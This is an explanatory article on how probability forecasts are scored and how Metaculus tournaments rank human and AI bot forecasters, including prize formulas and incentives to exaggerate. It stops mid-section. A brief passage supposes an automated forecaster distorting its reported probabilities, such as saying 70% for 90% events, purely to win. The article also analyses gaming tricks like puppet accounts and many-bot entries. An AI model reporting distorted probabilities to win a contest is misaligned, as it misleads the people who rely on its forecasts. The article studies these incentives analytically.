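# Judging forecasters' track records when AI makes predictions cheap

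## How a probability forecast is scored

A probability forecast is a number that expresses how likely a forecaster thinks a future event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls before the summer. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. With many forecasts, a scorer can compare the probabilities with what happened, and the scored forecasts form the forecaster's track record. Meteorologists have worked this way since the middle of the twentieth century. From the 2010s on, forecasting tournaments applied the method to elections, wars and prices, and their organisers used the results to identify superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. More recently, tournaments have also included bots, which are AI systems that enter forecasts without a person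 deciding each one. Many of the public comparisons between people and bots come from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from both and publishes its scoring rules.

### Questions and resolutions

A forecasting question is a statement about the future with written rules for deciding the outcome. In the bot tournament that Metaculus ran in early 2026, one question asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the form that opens the way to a US stock market listing, before March 15. The named form and date leave little room for dispute, and a question's text usually adds background, exact criteria and fine print for unusual cases. The official decision on how a question turned out is called its resolution. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that another question in the tournament, on the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, resolved as $4.103, a figure from the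 US Energy Information Administration.

The gasoline question is numeric, so a forecaster answers it by spreading probability over possible prices. A multiple-choice question calls for a probability on each option. The simplest kind of question is binary, which resolves Yes or No, and a forecast of 80% means an 80% chance of Yes. The common scores for a binary question all depend only on p, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. After a forecast of 80%, p is 0.8 if the answer is Yes and 0.2 if it is No.

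### The Brier score and the log score

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed the best-known score in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. For a binary question, this equals (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a record's Brier score is the average over its questions. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

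Published Brier scores use two different scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for Yes and for No, so its scores are twice those on the usual scale. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, an essay by a hobbyist who builds a bot, halves the published results of the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that produced the first superforecasters, to convert them to the usual scale. The converted scores are about 0.14 for the best superforecasters and 0.20 for everyone else.

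The log score is ln p, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 if that probability was 100% and negative otherwise, so higher is better. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If a forecaster puts 99% on an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is −4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score would rise only to 0.998, while the log score would fall to −6.9. If the event does happen, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* puts the gain in log score from the bolder forecast at 0.009. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast later.

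Metaculus prevents this by accepting only binary forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Some bot builders set tighter limits, since a bot that misreads a news story can be both certain and wrong. The evidence that this helps is mixed. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' analyses, 38% of the winning bots of autumn 2025 capped their forecasts, and among the winners, those that did tended to score higher (correlation 0.48). In Metaculus' spring 2026 survey of bot makers, *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, the correlation was close to zero (−0.03).

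### The Baseline score

Log scores are awkward to read because they are never positive. Metaculus rescales them into the Baseline score, which measures a forecast against one that treats all outcomes as equally likely. For a binary question the formula is

Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ p).

A 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores +100. At the lowest permitted value of p, 0.1%, the score is −897, which nearly cancels the gains from nine perfect forecasts. The forecast that scores 0 is 1/N for a multiple-choice question with N options, and a flat spread over the permitted range for a numeric question.

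As of November 2023, the median Baseline score on binary questions across Metaculus was +17, out of a maximum of 100. Metaculus averages the score over the time a question is open, so a person who gave the right answer a 56% probability for that whole time would score +17 (2^(0.17 − 1) ≈ 0.56).

### Why honest reporting pays

A score is of little use if forecasters can improve it by reporting probabilities they do not believe. The most obvious rule, in which the score is p, the probability given to what happened, has this flaw. If the question is how likely a fair die is to land on six, the honest answer of about 17% scores 0.72 on average. An answer of 5% scores 0.80, and 0% scores 0.83, the highest average possible.

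A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability he or she believes. The Baseline score is one. Metaculus' example is a forecaster who believes that a question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes. If she says so, she gets +68 for a Yes and −132 for a No, and she expects 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. The same sum for other answers gives:

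| Forecast she reports | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline if Yes | +26 | +68 | +85 | +93 |
| Baseline if No | −32 | −132 | −232 | −332 |
| What she expects, believing 80% | +15 | +28 | +21 | +8 |

Raising a forecast from 80% to 90% adds 17 points if the event happens and subtracts 100 if it doesn't. If the event has an 80% chance of happening, the change lowers the expected score by about 6 points.

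Honest reporting gives the best expected score at any probability, not just 80%. Let q be the probability of Yes that the forecaster believes and r the one she reports. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which rearranges to (r − q)² + q(1 − q). She controls only the first term, which is zero when r = q. Her expected log score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = q, the only point where its slope is zero. A forecaster who believes 80% but reports 90% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.01.

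These results hold on average. On a single question, a forecaster who exaggerates usually looks better. In the table, the 90% forecast beats the 80% forecast whenever the answer is Yes, which is four times in five. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), written with the forecasting startup Mantic, simulates this effect on a numeric question. An overconfident forecast scored higher than a perfectly calibrated one in 60% of 250 simulated worlds, but the calibrated forecast's log score was 1.16 higher on average because the overconfident one did so badly in the remaining worlds. A short record can therefore make a forecaster who overstates look better than they are, and a contest that pays only the top places can make overstating worthwhile even under a proper rule.

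### The Peer score

The Baseline score sets a forecaster against a coin. The Peer score sets a forecaster against the other people and bots who answered the same question. Its formula is

Peer = 100 × (own ln p − the mean ln p of the others).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla forecast a binary question at 90%, 70% and 40%, and it resolves Yes. Their log scores are −0.105, −0.357 and −0.916. Ben's and Carla's scores average −0.636, so Ana's Peer score is 100 × (−0.105 + 0.636), or +53.1. The same method gives Ben's and Carla's Peer scores.

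| Forecaster | Forecast | Baseline if Yes | Peer if Yes | Peer if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | +84.8 | +53.1 | −144.5 |
| Ben | 70% | +48.5 | +15.4 | +20.3 |
| Carla | 40% | −32.2 | −68.5 | +124.2 |

Each Peer column always adds up to zero because every difference between two forecasters is added once and subtracted once. The score is still proper because Ana cannot change the others' forecasts, so she gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes.

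Ben comes out ahead whether the answer is Yes or No. The mean of the others' logarithms is the logarithm of their geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of the product), which for Ana and Carla is 60% for Yes and 24% for No. These add up to only 84% because Ana and Carla disagree, and Ben's 70% and 30% are both higher. The Community Prediction, Metaculus' combined forecast, benefits from the same arithmetic. It is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, it tends to sit in the middle of a scattered crowd, and its Peer score is positive on most questions. Metaculus used to score people directly against the Community Prediction, and says that most of them ended up below zero and many found this demoralizing.

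A Peer score can also be converted back into probabilities. GreeneiBot2, the winning bot of the spring 2026 tournament, averaged +18.9 under a version of the score that counts only the forecast in place at one fixed time. Since e to the power of 0.189 is about 1.21, the bot typically gave the actual outcome about 21% more probability than its rivals did, for instance 60% where they gave 50%.

### Calibration and telling events apart

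Both the Brier score and the log score measure a mix of two abilities, calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either one without the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to events that won't.

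Three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 50 resolve Yes. The first says 50% every time. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and his Brier score is 0.25. The second says 80% on 50 questions, of which 40 resolve Yes, and 20% on the other 50, of which 10 resolve Yes. She is also perfectly calibrated, and she gets a better score of 0.16 because her forecasts do distinguish them. The third divides the questions the same way but says 95% and 5%. He discriminates as well as the second forecaster but scores 0.1825 because he is overconfident.

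In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score always splits up like this, and AI researchers still use his method, for example in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The score equals the uncertainty in the questions themselves, minus a term for discrimination, plus a penalty for miscalibration. For the third forecaster the sum is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.0225. (Murphy's name for the discrimination term was "resolution", which has nothing to do with the resolution of a question.)

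Calibration is much easier to fix than discrimination. If a bot's 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, its builder can fit a curve to past results and use it to adjust every new forecast. Metaculus tried this on bot forecasts from the first half of 2025 and improved the average Brier score on binary questions by 0.016 without giving the bots any new information. No such formula exists for discrimination, because it requires knowing something about the events.

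Researchers now often report calibration and discrimination separately. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a model trained with the log score as its reward answered 965 questions drawn from the news, 28.5% of which came true. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average. Its discrimination, the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not, was 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5. Its Brier score was 0.165, about a fifth lower than the 0.204 that someone who knew only the overall rate would have scored by answering 28.5% every time.

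Large crowds can be well calibrated too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### What a raw score leaves out

Whether a Brier score of 0.135 is good depends on the questions. A forecaster who knew the exact probability q of every event would expect a Brier score of q(1 − q) on each, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Someone who answered 10% to all the 5% questions would expect 0.05, and would look five times better than a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities but was asked only about coin tosses. The Baseline score has the same problem, since a forecaster who knew the exact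 probabilities would expect +71 on the 5% questions and 0 on the coin tosses.

Counting right answers is an even worse way to score forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

Published comparisons often have this problem. The 0.135 is the score of OpenAI's model o3 in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which lists it beside human crowd scores of 0.149 and 0.121 from two earlier studies. Each score comes from a different set of questions, and the paper warns that such scores are not directly comparable. We can't tell from them whether o3 forecast better than one crowd and worse than the other, or just had questions of medium difficulty. The Peer score removes much of this problem because it compares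 forecasters on the same question. But it depends on who the other forecasters are, and forecasters who can choose their questions can still improve their scores by choosing well.

### The price of a forecast

These rules were developed when a careful forecast took real work. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026 that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks; in an essay that July, he had put the cost at tens of thousands. Good Judgment, though, promises answers within days in *Who are the Superforecasters?*, its page for prospective clients. Few people would pay for a hundred such forecasts just to see how the forecaster did.

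For the July essay, Alexander tried an AI forecaster from the startup FutureSearch. He asked it whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several AI agents to research the question, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is reassuring, but none of the forecasts can be scored for many years.

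Eight dollars is toward the expensive end. In the tests for *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast when it researched each question from scratch and $3.90 when it kept notes from one date to the next. The fifteen best bots in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament spent around $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for those in the bottom half. Hobbyists spend far less. *Deploying a Forecasting Bot* reports cutting the cost of Metaculus' template bot from 10.9 cents a question to 0.4 cents, or about $2 for 500 questions, with some expected loss of accuracy. It is uncertain how much spending more improves accuracy. Among 39 bots in the spring 2026 survey, cost per question and score were only weakly correlated (0.17), and the correlation could easily have been due to chance.

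Cheap forecasts are no longer necessarily bad. Mantic trained a forecasting agent from a small model, Inkling 2 Small, and tested it on 200 numeric questions. The agent was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Mantic then had it make 100,000 forecasts of the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500 under 50 scenarios, each both as if the scenario happens and as if it does not. The companies will eventually report only about 1,000 figures to check these forecasts against. Each scenario will either happen or not, so at least half of the forecasts assume something that will turn out false, and nobody will ever be able to score them.

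## How tournaments turn scores into ranks and prizes

To rank forecasters, a contest has to combine each entrant's scores on individual questions, and the ranking can depend as much on how the scores are combined as on the scores themselves. The main choice is whether to add the scores or average them. Adding favours whoever answers the most questions, because each good answer raises the total. Averaging ignores the number of answers, so someone with a few lucky ones can come first. Metaculus uses both methods, in three rankings with different rules.

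### Sums, averages and the coverage floor

Baseline Accuracy, the simplest of the three, adds up a forecaster's Baseline scores over all the questions in a period of one or more calendar years. Metaculus wanted a number that people could reliably raise with time, effort and skill. Beating a flat forecast is easy, so each additional question usually adds points.

When Metaculus launched this ranking, a reader objected that anyone could collect endless points by copying the Community Prediction, the site's combined forecast. Metaculus conceded that a copier would score highly, but said that hiding the Community Prediction when a question opens reduces the problem. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, had described the same weakness in the earlier points system. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that a newcomer who copied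 the median without thinking could reach the top 100 within a few months. They doubted that people would enjoy this for long, but that limit doesn't apply to bots.

Peer Accuracy is for people who would rather work hard on fewer questions. It divides the sum of a forecaster's Peer scores by the sum of their coverage, where coverage is the share of a question's open time during which they had a forecast standing. One question answered from start to finish adds 1 to the total. If the total is below 30, Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* treats it as 30:

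Peer Accuracy = sum of Peer scores ÷ (total coverage or 30, whichever is larger).

Metaculus adopted this rule after two others failed. It first ranked people by a plain average, and the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the top places went to people who had answered between 30 and 40. When Metaculus moved the threshold, the winners were again people close to it. Anyone who missed the threshold by one question was also left out of the ranking. Metaculus solved these problems by adding imaginary questions with a score of 0 until everyone had at least 40. A forecaster with ten questions averaging +40 would then count as having 40 questions averaging +10.

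In 2024 Metaculus lowered the floor from 40 to 30 and began dividing by coverage instead of by the number of questions. The old method penalized people for joining a question late. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who averages +20 on 40 questions, then joins another question halfway through and does just as well on it from then on. That question earns +10, because Metaculus counts the missed half as 0, so the old average drops to 810 ÷ 41, or 19.8. Dividing by coverage gives 810 ÷ 40.5, or 20.

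The floor corrects for a short record by counting the missing questions as no better than average. Once a forecaster's coverage reaches 30, the correction stops, so a record of 30 questions counts as much as one of 300.

### Tournament ranks and squared prizes

Tournaments use a third rule, which Metaculus introduced in March 2024. A forecaster's rank depends on the sum of their Peer scores over all the tournament's questions, and unanswered questions count as 0. Some questions have a weight below 1, typically because they are highly correlated with others in the same tournament. Without the lower weights, for instance, one good guess about an election could earn points on several questions.

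A forecaster who leaves a question blank gets a zero, the same score as an exactly average forecaster, so skipping it doesn't put them behind the field's average. When it announced the summer 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus told latecomers that they would start in the middle of the leaderboard with 0 points. A bot expected to do worse than its rivals would rank higher by not forecasting.

If a forecaster's sum is S, their share of the prize money is S² divided by the total of everyone's S². Those with a negative sum get nothing. Metaculus says squaring encourages people to answer every question and to answer early, since doubling their sum quadruples their prize. Prizes under $50 go back into the pool for those with higher scores, which saves Metaculus the cost of sending many small payments.

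Squaring also discourages forecasters from splitting a record between two accounts. Someone with a sum of 1,000 has a square of 1,000,000. If they split the questions between two accounts and each had a sum of 500, the squares would add up to only 500,000.

### One example under every rule

Suppose a person answers 40 questions with an average Peer score of +20, a bot answers 300 with an average of +6, and a newcomer answers 3 with an average of +50. All three have full coverage, every question has a weight of 1, and they are the only forecasters whose Peer scores add up to more than zero.

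| Rule | Person | Bot | Newcomer | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (tournament rank) | 800 | 1,800 | 150 | Bot |
| Plain average | 20 | 6 | 50 | Newcomer |
| Average with a floor of 30 (Peer Accuracy) | 20 | 6 | 5 | Person |
| Average with the old floor of 40 | 20 | 6 | 3.75 | Person |
| Prize share, proportional to the square of the sum | 16.4% | 83.0% | 0.6% | Bot |
| Prize share, if proportional to the sum itself | 29.1% | 65.5% | 5.5% | Bot |

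Each of the three comes first under at least one rule. If these averages were Baseline scores, the bot would also lead on Baseline Accuracy, with the same 1,800 points.

The person is more than three times as good as the bot per question but gets about a fifth of its prize. To match the bot's prize, they would have to answer 90 questions just as well, which would take many evenings. The bot's 300 forecasts cost $420 at the $1.40 per question that the best bots spent in autumn 2025. The newcomer would get $58 from a $10,000 pool, just above the minimum.

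The floor of 30 cuts the newcomer's average of +50 to +5, just behind the bot. Three more questions at the same average would raise this to +10, ahead of the bot. With those extra questions, the old floor of 40 would have given them +7.5, also ahead of the bot.

### The spring 2026 bot tournament

The choice of rule affected the rankings in spring 2026, when 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. The bot winstonBot answered 137 of them and finished 21st, and futuresearch answered 51 and finished 41st. According to Metaculus, both had average scores that would have put them in the top five.

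winstonBot and futuresearch answered too few questions to come close to the top. The tenth-place bot had a sum of 3,750. To match it, winstonBot would have needed an average of +27 and futuresearch an average of +74, while the winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged +18.9. If futuresearch had averaged about +18, its sum would have been 918, and GreeneiBot2 would have won about 35 times as much prize money under the squared formula.

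Some bots in the top ten also ranked below others with lower average scores. Preseen-Chestnut had a slightly higher average than Preseen-Atlas but answered 228 questions to Atlas's 290, and finished fifth while Atlas finished second. CumulativeBot averaged +16.0 over 246 questions and came eighth, behind two bots that averaged about +14 and +13.5 but answered nearly every question.

Metaculus defends the sum because a bot with few forecasts may have been lucky, and because a sum gives makers a reason to answer more questions, which narrows the margin of error on everyone's average. Both arguments are good in a contest between bots. Answering another question costs a bot maker very little, and the questions in this tournament opened one at a time, every two hours, day and night, so software could answer them all.

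But a summed score depends on how many questions a bot answered as well as how accurate it was. A bot that misses questions because its supplier has an outage, or because its maker joins in the second month, gets the same zeros as a bot that answered them with average accuracy. This matters more in tournaments with more questions. A reader choosing a bot for a new question will also care mostly about its average score and how certain that average is.

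Ranking by summed scores also affects comparisons between bots and people. Metaculus used sums to rank the bots alongside ten paid experts, its Pro forecasters, on 99 shared questions, and reported that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. The bot Preseen-Chestnut came 15th, although it averaged +23.2 on the 71 questions it answered, higher than six of the ten Pros. Those 71 questions may have suited it better than the other 28 would have, so neither its rank nor its average shows whether it forecast better than those six Pros.

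An average with a floor is a compromise, but the floor has to suit the contest. Peer Accuracy's floor of 30 would not have changed the averages of futuresearch or winstonBot, since both had answered more than 30 questions. With a floor of 150, an average of +18 would have shrunk to about +6 for a bot with 51 questions and to about +16 for one with 137.

Metaculus acknowledges that ranking by average score, whatever the floor, can also discourage good forecasts. A forecaster who averages +20 and expects +10 on the next question can expect to lower their average by answering it, even though their forecast would be better than most. Ranking by the sum of scores gives them a reason to answer any question on which they expect to beat the field.

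### Why exaggerating can pay

Under a proper scoring rule, honesty gives the best expected score, but it may not give the best chance of coming first.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters answer one question and the better score wins. One believes the event has an 80% chance, the other 90%. If both report what they believe, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises from 20% to 80%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.172.

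Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this kind of contest in 2007. In their model, as Witkowski and colleagues summarize it, two forecasters report on a single event, and each cares partly about their score and partly about a bonus for beating the other. A proper score alone would lead them to report what they believe. The more they care about rank, the further they depart from this, typically by reporting more extreme probabilities.

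Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the games of the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modeled both the games and the entries his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes. The probabilities he submitted were therefore not simply his best estimates.

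Sempere and Lawsen measured the incentive by simulation. They put a perfect forecaster, who knows the true distribution behind every question, in a tournament with 30 others. The tournament had five numeric questions, used the Metaculus scoring rule of the time and gave prizes to the top three. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly. Chance alone would give about 10%, so even perfect knowledge helps little over five questions. Distorting the forecast on one question could raise the rate to 16.2%, and distorting two could raise it to 17.3%.

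These gains are probably a little too high. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, and Sempere and Lawsen picked the best result from a range of distortions. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with the theory, and they describe the 16.2% as a lower bound because a forecaster could distort more than one question.

Some prizes are titles or medals rather than money. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gives its top 2% of forecasters with more than 100 predictions a chance at the title of superforecaster. Metaculus gives gold medals to the top 1% in each ranking, silver to the next 1% and bronze to the next 3%. A forecaster just below one of these cutoffs has the same reason to gamble as one just short of a cash prize.

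### Whether more questions solve the problem

Metaculus says its tournament scoring is "essentially proper" with a sufficiently large number of independent questions, but doesn't say how many are enough. The reasoning is that a gamble that helps on one question tends to lose points over hundreds. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, the benefit of distorting the forecast on one question shrank a great deal after about ten questions. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each question makes up less of the total score when there are more questions, and a forecaster can distort all ten forecasts.

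How fast the incentive to exaggerate shrinks depends on the prize formula. With squared prizes, the expected square of a forecaster's summed scores equals the square of the expected sum plus the variance, a measure of how much the sum can vary. A forecaster therefore gains from either a higher expected sum or a more variable one. A small exaggeration always slightly raises the expected prize, because it increases the variance while barely lowering the expected score, which is flat around the honest answer. As the number of questions grows, the square of the expected sum grows with the square of that number, while the variance grows only in proportion to it, so the best amount of exaggeration shrinks.

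Suppose a forecaster believes that each of 100 independent events has an 80% chance, while everyone else says 70%. If she answers honestly, her expected Peer score is about +2.6 per question. If she says 84% every time, her expected sum falls by more than a fifth, but the expected square of her sum, counting negative sums as zero, rises by about 16%. In a large field, her expected prize would rise by about the same percentage. With 300 such questions, the answer that maximizes her expected prize is about 81%, and it raises the prize by less than 3%.

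The leaders of a long tournament have even less reason to exaggerate. The 95% confidence interval for GreeneiBot2's average in spring 2026 ran from 15.2 to 22.6. Uncertainty of that size adds only about 1% to the expected square of its total score. For a bot with the same uncertainty and a true average of +3, it would add about 40%. These numbers support Metaculus' claim well for the top of the table but rather poorly for the middle. The claim also assumes that questions are independent. If many of them depend on the same event, the effective number of questions is smaller and exaggerating is more attractive.

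Metaculus' previous formula, used until March 2024, was much worse in this respect, because extreme forecasts gave the largest expected prize. The prize was proportional to coverage times the exponential of a forecaster's summed log scores, each measured against the crowd's median. An exponential undoes a logarithm, so for a single question the prize grew at least in proportion to the probability given to the right answer. This is close to the naive rule under which the best forecast for rolling a six is 0%. Adding more questions didn't help, because the exponential of a sum is a product, and the expected product of independent factors is largest when each factor's expected value is as large as possible.

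In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found a case where, contrary to common belief, forecasters in a winner-take-all contest don't become honest as the number of questions grows. In their model, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, either 90% or 10%, say, and the others know nothing and answer 50%. The best total Brier score wins. However many questions there are, the expert is more likely to win if she moves her forecasts toward her rivals', for instance by saying 70% when she knows the probability is 90%.

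She is like a sports team that slows the game down when it is well ahead. Suppose she knows that each of 32 events has a 90% chance of happening. If she forecasts 90% for each, rivals who forecast 50% beat her only if ten or more events fail to happen. If she forecasts 70%, they beat her only if thirteen or more fail to happen. Her expected score is worse at 70%, but it varies less, and she already has a large lead.

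The gain from hedging is small, however. She loses about once in 1,200 contests with honest forecasts and about once in 180,000 with hedged ones, so moving every forecast by 20 percentage points improves her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a point. Many people wouldn't bother, but an automated system whose only objective is to win might. Anyone who then used its forecasts would get 70% for events with a 90% chance.

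Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will report close to what they believe if each is uncertain about the other's forecasts and thinks the contest is reasonably close, with a chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. The bound on how far their reports stray from their beliefs shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. But more questions also reveal differences in skill, and once one forecaster is clearly ahead, these conditions no longer hold.

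With more than two good forecasters, each has to beat the best of all the others, which usually takes some luck. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect that in a typical contest, with several strong forecasters and many weaker ones, even the strong ones will exaggerate. They have not proved this, though it fits what winners like Landgraf have reported. They also conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins when there are enough questions. If so, a long contest can identify good forecasters even if their forecasts are distorted. One remedy they suggest is to show less of the leaderboard during the contest, because people distort their forecasts most when they know they are far ahead or far behind.

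### Prizes by lottery

Organizers could avoid the problem by paying all forecasters according to their scores. Few do, because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer than many small payments.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest that picks a single winner by a fixed rule cannot make honesty strictly the best choice in every case. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so some different forecasts must always lead to the same result. A forecaster who gets the same result from reporting 80% and 80.001% has no strict incentive to report the one they believe.

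Their alternative is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. Each of n forecasters starts with a chance of 1/n, and the organizer adds 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others. The score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carla, who said 90%, 70% and 40% about an event that happened, the scores are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.64. Ana would have a 40.5% chance of winning the prize, Ben 36.5% and Carla 23%. Each forecaster's chance of winning is now a proper score, so honest forecasting maximizes it.

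Dividing each score by the total would also produce chances that add up to 100%, but it would spoil the incentive to forecast honestly. The total depends on how the question turns out, so forecasters would lean toward the less likely outcome, where the total is smaller. Metaculus' prize formula also divides by a total, but in a large tournament one person's forecast has little effect on that total.

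The lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so with 173 the best forecaster would win at most 1.2% of the time. A second version holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. But each lottery favours the better forecaster only slightly, so getting close to 100% could take a great many questions in a large field.

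### Several entries by one maker

All these arguments assume one entry per forecaster. That is a natural assumption for people, but a bot maker can copy a bot in seconds.

Metaculus has loosened its limit on how many bots a user can enter. Its first bot tournament, in the third quarter of 2024, allowed only one per person or team. Under its general competition rules (Metaculus, 2025), anyone who enters a competition more than once loses all their entries, and bots can't win prizes unless the contest allows it. But a contest's own rules take precedence, and the spring 2026 rules on Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* page allow "one prize-eligible bot per user", so a user may enter other bots as long as only one can win money. Two bots with the name of the company Preseen finished in the top ten.

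The limit on prizes matters because squaring, which punishes a maker for splitting one record in two, does nothing against a maker who duplicates it. In the example of the person, the bot and the newcomer, two identical bots with 1,800 points each would take about 91% of the money between them, compared with 83% for one. (Peer scores would fall slightly, since each copy would be among the other's rivals.)

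Entering several different bots is more useful than entering several copies of one, because each can take a different gamble and only one needs to succeed. In an extreme case, a contest has ten Yes-or-No questions and a prize for first place. There are 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a maker with 1,024 bots could have each one forecast a different combination at near-certainty, and one bot would have an almost perfect record. The bots wouldn't need to do any research, and even at the 0.4 cents per question that one hobbyist paid for real forecasts, they would cost about $41 in total.

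Longer tournaments rule out this trick, because the number of combinations doubles with every question. But a maker still benefits from choosing the best of several results. The top bots' averages in spring 2026 had a standard error of about 2 points. If ten equally good bots had independent errors of that size, the top scorer would be expected to finish about 3 points above its true level. That is roughly the gap between GreeneiBot2 and manticAI, which came fourth. Bots by the same maker tend to make the same mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller.

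A one-prize limit removes much of the financial benefit of entering several bots if the maker has to name the eligible bot in advance. The maker can still get publicity by advertising whichever bot did best.

Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could also create puppet accounts that make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, which would raise her relative score. Suppose 100 rivals have an average log score of −0.5 on a question. If she adds one puppet that forecasts 99.9% and another that forecasts 0.1%, one of them will score −6.9, and her Peer score will rise by about 6 points whatever the answer is. Everyone else who answered the question gains about as much, so she benefits only relative to people who skipped it. The trick therefore works best on questions few others answer.

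Metaculus itself runs more bots than anyone. In spring 2026 it entered 65, most with the same prompt but different AI models, to compare the models. None competed for prize money, and the best came 18th. Metaculus reported how many it had entered, so readers know this was the best result out of 65.

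## How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event scores well on some questions and badly on others. A less accurate forecaster can therefore come out ahead, and the chance of this falls only slowly as the number of questions grows. Niall MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an example equivalent to forecasting fair coin tosses. One forecaster always says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each toss. Another says either 40% or 60%, so he is always ten percentage points off. He scores 0.16 when the side he favors comes up and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an expected average of 0.26.

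The second forecaster is worse by 0.01 per question, but luck moves each of his scores by about 0.10. After one question he is almost as likely to be ahead as behind. After 100 questions he has a 16% chance of being ahead, and after 400 about 2%.

### The standard error of an average

These chances depend on the standard error, which measures how far an average score is likely to be from the average over an endless run of questions. It equals the standard deviation of the scores on single questions (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) divided by the square root of the number of questions, so halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. After 100 questions, the second forecaster's standard error is 0.10 ÷ 10, or 0.01, which is as large as his disadvantage.

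In spring 2026 Metaculus compared the combined forecast of its ten Pros with the combined forecast of ten leading bots. It used the head-to-head score, which is a Peer score with only two entrants. Over the 99 shared questions the bots averaged −1.25, a narrow win for the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37.

That interval extends 3.62 points on each side of the average. A 95% interval for 99 questions extends 1.98 standard errors on each side, so the standard error is 1.82 points. The standard deviation per question is the standard error times the square root of 99, or about 18 points, which is more than fourteen times the gap between the teams.

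The number of questions needed to confirm a gap of 1.25 points depends on two error rates that the tester chooses. In a 5% test, two equally good forecasters appear to differ only 5% of the time, so the average difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real gap. For a power of 80%, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error would then have to fall to 1.25 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.45 points. With a spread of 18 points per question, that takes roughly 1,650 independent questions. With 99 questions, the test had only about a 10% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

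The number of questions grows with the square of the spread and shrinks with the square of the gap:

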